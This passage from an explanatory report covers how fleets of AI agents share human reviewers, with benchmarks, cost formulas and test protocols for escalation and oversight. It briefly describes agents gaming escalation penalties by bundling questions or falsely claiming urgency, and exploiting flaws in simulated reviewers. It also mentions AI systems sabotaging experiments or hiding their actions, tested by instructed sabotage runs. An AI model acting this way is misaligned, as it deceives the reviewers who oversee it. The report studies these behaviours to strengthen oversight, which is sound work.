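Changing the model can also upset the balance, even within one model family. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the escalation thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points.

#### Agents game the charge

If every message carries the same penalty, an agent can lower its total penalty by putting ten questions in one message, which saves the reviewer no time. Trinh and colleagues blocked this by crediting each question with at most one missing fact and rejecting very broad questions. Penalizing agents for each minute of reviewer time would also discourage it, but could teach them to write requests that people approve quickly without understanding them.

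If training penalizes agents for escalating but exempts urgent cases, agents learn to call their cases urgent. Training therefore needs the same safeguards as an emergency channel, with audits of urgency claims and penalties for false ones.

### Restraint in shared-resource games

Language models might limit their escalations without being trained to if they understood that others need the same reviewers. The best-known test of this kind of restraint is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In one version, several copies of a model fish in the same lake, talk to each other and decide each month how much to catch. The remaining fish reproduce, but the stock collapses if the models take too much. Only the most powerful models managed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Models did better when the researchers had them consider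 what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

Developers have since replaced those models, and in the more recent study by Ezaki and colleagues, groups of agents instead used too little of a shared resource. Agents may therefore use too much or too little, depending on the model and on the game's description of the resource.

Neither result transfers directly to reviewers. A lake stays empty once its fish stock collapses, but reviewers have more time the next day. Fish are also equally valuable to everyone, while some escalations matter more than others, so restraint helps only if agents hold back the less important ones.

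### What researchers have tried with real reviewers

No published experiment appears to have trained a fleet of language-model agents that share real human reviewers. The closest study is the purchasing test by Wang and colleagues, but it used a script in place of a person and didn't train the agents.

The other experiments each cover part of the problem. Berant et al. and Trinh et al. trained language models to ask questions, but they trained each model alone, with another model giving the answers. DeCCaF and FALCON limit the workload of simulated experts, who decide cases for a classifier. The Berkeley experiments used several robots and real people, but the robots pushed blocks, and their sensors and failed movements could show when they were stuck.

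Training with real reviewers would be slow and expensive, since reinforcement learning can require many thousands of attempts. A team would probably have to train its agents against a simulated reviewer, built from records of how long its staff take and how often they make mistakes. The agents could then learn to exploit whatever the simulation gets wrong. For example, if the simulated reviewer never tires, training gives the agents no reason to escalate less when a real reviewer is tired.

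## Measuring how well a fleet uses its reviewers

Suppose a company tests each new agent with one reviewer, who can handle 20 escalations an hour, and approves the agent if the reviewer answers within 15 minutes on average. Two agents, each directing a group of sub-agents, send nine escalations an hour each. Tested alone, each gets answers in about 5.5 minutes on average and passes. When the company runs both with the same reviewer, they send 18 escalations an hour and the average answer takes 30 minutes.

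Checking how well each agent chooses its questions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because all 18 cases may need a person. Counting questions doesn't help much either, since an agent that rarely asks may know the answers or may be guessing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing agents together, in the configuration the organisation will deploy, over many rounds of interaction, because some failures take that long to build up.

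### What current benchmarks measure

Tests of when agents ask for help have improved quickly, but they nearly always give each agent a person to itself. HiL-Bench, the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, has 300 tasks with 1,131 facts that are missing, vague or contradictory. They kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given every fact. They score the questions with:

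Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a missing fact, and recall is the share of missing facts it asks about. An agent that uncovers four of five missing facts by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 14.5%.

In April 2026 the best of the four models solved 24% of the tasks when it had to decide what to ask. By 5 December, Muse Wonder 1.0 had reached 80% on Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 77%. These figures are unlabeled but appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Better models account for only part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 24% to 38% on the same benchmark, which suggests that the test conditions also changed.

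The "human" in HiL-Bench is a language model that supplies a fact if the agent's question targets that fact and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". It answers immediately and serves only one agent, so an agent's score doesn't depend on how many other agents are waiting.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju score each decision against a fixed penalty for escalating. After they trained Qwen3.5-9B to work through the arithmetic, it chose correctly in all but one borderline case, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. A fleet of such agents could still overload a reviewer, because a fixed penalty doesn't include the delay each escalation causes for other cases.

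Other researchers measure how demanding the questions are. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, calculate:

attention cost = sum over all questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

A language model rates the last two terms from 0 to 1. A clear question that only the user can answer adds little more than 1, while a confusing question about something the agent could have looked up adds nearly 3. The researchers showed people pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, people judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more work 75% of the time.

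Zhang and colleagues then gave eight models customer-service tasks with simulated users. Without a limit, the models averaged 2.84 questions per task. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on attention by 36% to 73% and preserved 86% to 94% of the task reward. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking. But the limit applies to each task separately, so 30 agents with two questions each could still send 60 at once.

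None of these benchmarks makes agents compete for a reviewer. The purchasing study by Wang and colleagues did, but it used a script instead of a human reviewer.

### Measures for a whole fleet

A fleet needs several measures, because each can look good while the fleet does badly:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | Harm from missed escalations ÷ harm at stake in all cases that needed a person | Leaves out harm that nobody has discovered |
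| Worst urgent waits | Average wait of the slowest 5% of urgent cases | Looks better if it leaves out unanswered cases |
| Useful share | Escalations that changed the outcome ÷ all escalations | Rises when agents drop worthwhile checks |
| Value per reviewer minute | (Harm prevented − harm from waiting) ÷ reviewer minutes | Favours asking about only a few obvious cases |
| Catch rate under load | Errors reviewers caught ÷ errors they saw, at each level of load | Covers only errors that someone later identified |
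| Fairness | Differences between users in waits for equally urgent cases, and in reviewer time | Equal waits can hide very unequal use |

An escalation counts as missed if it reaches a person too late, so a team has to define "too late" for each type of case. *SARC* compares the expected wait with the period in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, review is ineffective even when the reviewers have spare capacity overall. *SARC* then requires the system to treat the action as denied.

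A comparison of averages can still hide late answers. When 15 cases arrive each hour and a reviewer can handle 20, the average case takes 12 minutes. But if an agent's action becomes permanent after 30 minutes, about 8% of the answers arrive too late. At 18 cases an hour, 37% do. The average case then takes 30 minutes, and the slowest 5% take two hours on average.

To calculate the useful share, the team has to record what each agent would have done without an answer. A low share isn't necessarily bad. If one in ten deletions is wrong, nine in ten reviews change nothing, but checking every deletion may still be worthwhile.

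Fairness depends on whom the reviewers serve. Suppose one user runs 20 agents, ten others run one each, and all the agents ask equally often. If the reviewers take cases in order of arrival, everyone waits equally long, but the first user gets two-thirds of the reviewers' time. That may be fine inside a company if those 20 agents do the most valuable work. The other ten would have reason to object if all 11 users were customers who paid the same fee.

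### A policy that escalates less and does worse

Suppose that 40 cases in an eight-hour day need a person. Missing one of them usually leads to two hours of rework, but for two of the 40 it leads to 100 hours. The reviewer spends three minutes on each case and judges every one correctly, and an hour of waiting is as bad as an hour of rework. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Sparing policy | Generous policy |
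|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 60 | 120 |
| Cases needing a person that reached one | 30 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Useful share | 50% | 32% |
| Average time to an answer | 4.8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Value per reviewer hour | 51 hours | 41 hours |
| Rework from missed cases | 118 hours | 4 hours |
| Total waiting | 4.8 hours | 24 hours |
| Reviewer time | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| **Total loss** | **126 hours** | **34 hours** |

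The sparing policy sends half as many escalations, gets quicker answers, wastes fewer reviews and gains more per hour of the reviewer's time. But it loses almost four times as much because it misses one of the two serious cases.

The result depends on that one case. If the sparing policy had missed an ordinary case instead, it would have lost 28 hours in total and done better than the alternative. A team therefore has to compare policies over many days, including enough days with serious cases.

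### A test protocol

To compare policies fairly, a team should give each one the same agents, tasks and hidden dangers. It can then change one condition at a time.

A test can start by adding agents. If each agent escalates 0.5 cases an hour to one shared reviewer who can handle 20 an hour, the average time to an answer is 4 minutes with 10 agents, 6 minutes with 20, 12 minutes with 30 and an hour with 38. A test that stopped at 20 agents would miss most of this increase.

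Next, the team can remove reviewers, preferably partway through a run, since people go home while agents are still working. With 18 cases an hour, two reviewers answer in under 4 minutes on average. If one leaves, the average eventually rises to 30 minutes. Under a good policy, the agents would then hold back their least important questions.

The third test is a shock that affects every agent, such as an expired password. If 30 agents ask about it at once while the usual 15 cases an hour keep arriving, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by only five cases an hour and needs about six hours to clear it. The team should record the recovery time and plant an unrelated emergency during the surge to see how long it waits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests other faults to inject, including corrupted results, contradictory tool outputs and sub-agents that stop responding.

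The team should also label some routine cases urgent to measure how much exaggeration the queue can handle before real emergencies are delayed. It should label some emergencies routine to see whether anything besides the label can bring them to a person's attention.

Each result needs two reference points. One is the same fleet without coordination, where every agent follows its own rule and the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. The other is an ideal scheduler that knows every case's true value and when each will arrive. A policy's score is then:

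share of the gap closed = (loss without coordination − loss under the policy) ÷ (loss without coordination − ideal loss)

If the loss is 200 hours with uncoordinated agents, 80 with the policy and 50 with a scheduler with full knowledge of the future, the policy closes 80% of the gap. No real policy can match that scheduler, so a score below 100% doesn't prove that a better policy exists. The uncoordinated agents also need a sensible rule of their own, such as the singleton policy of Wang and colleagues, or the new policy will look better than it is.

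### Finding what nobody escalated

In a simulation, the team knows which cases needed a person. In live work, it can estimate missed harm by checking a random sample of the actions agents took without asking.

If the team checks risky actions more often, it has to weight the mistakes it finds accordingly. Suppose it checks 2% of routine actions and 25% of irreversible ones. Each mistake it finds in a routine action then stands for 50, and each one in an irreversible action stands for four. To estimate the total missed harm, the team multiplies each mistake's harm by the number it stands for and adds up the results.

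Even if 300 random checks find no missed escalations, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 100 a week in a fleet that takes 10,000 actions a week. At three minutes each, those 300 checks take 15 hours.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar sampling for companies that use AI in their own research. A company would randomly select code changes, data analyses and training logs that AI produced. It would record how closely people had reviewed each one, what defects it had, how serious the defects were and when someone found them.

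Comparing closely reviewed work with lightly reviewed work can be misleading, because people tend to give the riskiest work the closest review. That work may still have the most defects even after review removes many of them. Giving extra review to a randomly chosen subset of work would show how much the extra review helps.

### Planted cases

Sampling finds errors that bypassed the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes measuring how many errors reviewers catch in the cases they do see by planting known failures in the approval queue. These failures can be invented or replayed from past near misses.

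The team already knows the right answer to a case it invented, but for a past case, people first have to work out the answer, with as much time as they need. The team then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal load. If reviewers find nine of ten errors with unlimited time and five under normal load, time pressure or fatigue probably explains four of the misses. Catching the tenth error may require better information or different expertise.

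The framework also suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a completed piece of work, why it happened, and where someone could have stepped in. This tests whether they understood what the agents did, which a decision to approve or refuse may not reveal.

Planted cases use some of the reviewer attention they are meant to measure. At 18 cases an hour, adding one planted case every two hours raises the average time to an answer from 30 minutes to 40. Estimating the catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted cases, or five 40-hour weeks for one reviewer at that rate. Comparing busy periods with quiet ones takes twice as many. The team can check a random sample of past actions when the queue is short, but it has to plant some cases when reviewers are busy to learn how they perform under load.

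Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may help reviewers notice them. The measured rate would then overstate how often reviewers catch errors when none are planted. Planted cases can't show how reviewers would handle a kind of failure nobody has thought of. The software also has to stop a planted action from running if someone approves it.

### Whether oversight keeps pace with AI research

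Random samples and planted cases describe one team at one time. Chan and colleagues ask whether oversight keeps up as AI takes over more of the work at AI companies. They define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving fewer people who understand it. It can also narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time, improving monitoring tools or making fewer errors than people do.

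Several of the 14 proposed metrics relate to reviewers' attention. A company could use software to track how much time researchers spend checking AI output. It could list which actions AI systems may take without approval, and count incidents in which a system tried to sabotage an experiment or hide what it had done. It could also tell an AI system to attempt sabotage in a copy of the company's research environment and measure how often the usual safeguards catch it, though this wouldn't show how often a system would attempt sabotage without being told to.

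Chan and colleagues consider the time records and permission lists among the easiest oversight metrics to start with, and the samples of defects the hardest. The easy metrics are the least informative about whether review works. Researchers could spend more hours reviewing but read each item less carefully, and the time records would look better. An increase in serious defects in the samples while review hours held steady would be much stronger evidence of a growing gap.

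### Simulated reviewers

Running the full protocol with real people would take months and could expose them to dangerous workloads. With simulated reviewers, a team can run thousands of working days overnight, remove half the staff without risk, and know the right answer to every case.

But a simulated reviewer can lead the team to choose the wrong policy. Suppose 12 dangerous actions occur in a day. One policy sends the reviewer 50 cases, including ten of the dangerous ones, and another sends 100, including all 12. If the simulated reviewer always catches 90% of the dangerous actions it reviews, the second policy looks better, with an average of 10.8 caught instead of 9. If real reviewers catch 80% when they get 50 cases but only 60% when they get 100, the first policy is better, with an average of 8 caught instead of 7.2.

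Turan assumed the shape of his fatigue curve, so a team can't rely on it to choose a policy. The team would have to fit its own curve by planting cases at random points in its reviewers' working days, under different loads, and recording how many cases each person had handled since their last break. It would then need to check the curve's predictions on days it didn't use for fitting. Reviewers of contracts may tire differently from reviewers of code, so each kind of work needs its own data.

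Zhang and colleagues provide a useful example of how to check a simulation against people. They fixed the weights in their attention cost formula before collecting any human judgements, so the comparison tested the formula rather than just tuning it. But they checked only how much effort the questions seemed to take, not how people's answers changed after many questions.

Language models that play people or workplaces can also make mistakes unrelated to fatigue. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses language models to simulate the environments in which agents work. Some simulators invented rooms, dropped people from a roster or enforced rules that weren't in the task, and so failed agents that had acted correctly. In a hospital triage task, Claude Opus 4.6 passed with one simulator and failed with another. Two of the better simulators agreed on which of two agents was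 stronger in 24 of 28 comparisons. A team should therefore repeat its tests with a second simulator and read some of the failures before it blames a policy.

### A simulated software team

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates mixed teams of developers and agents over two years, in weekly steps. Developers talk to one another, monitor agents, review design proposals and resolve escalations, in that order, and write code in whatever time remains. Herbold searches for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios, counting salaries, the agents' AI model usage and damage from bugs that reach users.

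Agents escalate 1% to 3% of their completed work items, a range based on records of real coding sessions. Unanswered escalations join a queue. As the queue grows, the agents work more slowly, introduce more bugs and escalate more often, by up to 40% in the worst setting. The extra escalations can then make the shortage of human attention worse.

No data exist on how long an escalation takes to resolve, so Herbold assumes it takes as long as building a feature, which is one, two or four hours depending on the developer's skill. If 2% of features lead to an escalation and each escalation takes two hours, a team whose agents build 75 features a week would spend about three hours a week on escalations. At 1,000 features a week, escalations would take up one developer's full working week.

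A team that counts only escalations may badly underestimate the attention its agents need, because monitoring can take much more time. Herbold assumes 2.5 hours a week for each supervised agent, so ten agents take up 25 hours of a developer's week even if they never escalate. Monitoring alone fills a full-time developer's week at 16 to 27 agents, depending on how much good documentation helps. This limit follows directly from the assumed 2.5 hours, for which Herbold has only indirect evidence.

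Bugs that reached users were the largest expense, and the cheapest teams spent an average of 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. With capable agents, developers typically spent 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. An agent's ability mattered more than its price, because better agents introduced fewer bugs. Teams with the most capable agents cost less than teams without agents in 98.8% of comparisons, compared with 55.6% for teams with the least capable agents.

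The simulation can't show whether an urgent escalation reaches someone in time. It treats all escalations as equally important, and developers can't begin resolving one until the week after an agent raises it. Developers also work equally well no matter how many escalations they have already handled. Testing a fleet's escalation policy would require a model that simulates time in minutes, treats exposed passwords as more urgent than a question about code style, and includes reviewers who make mistakes.
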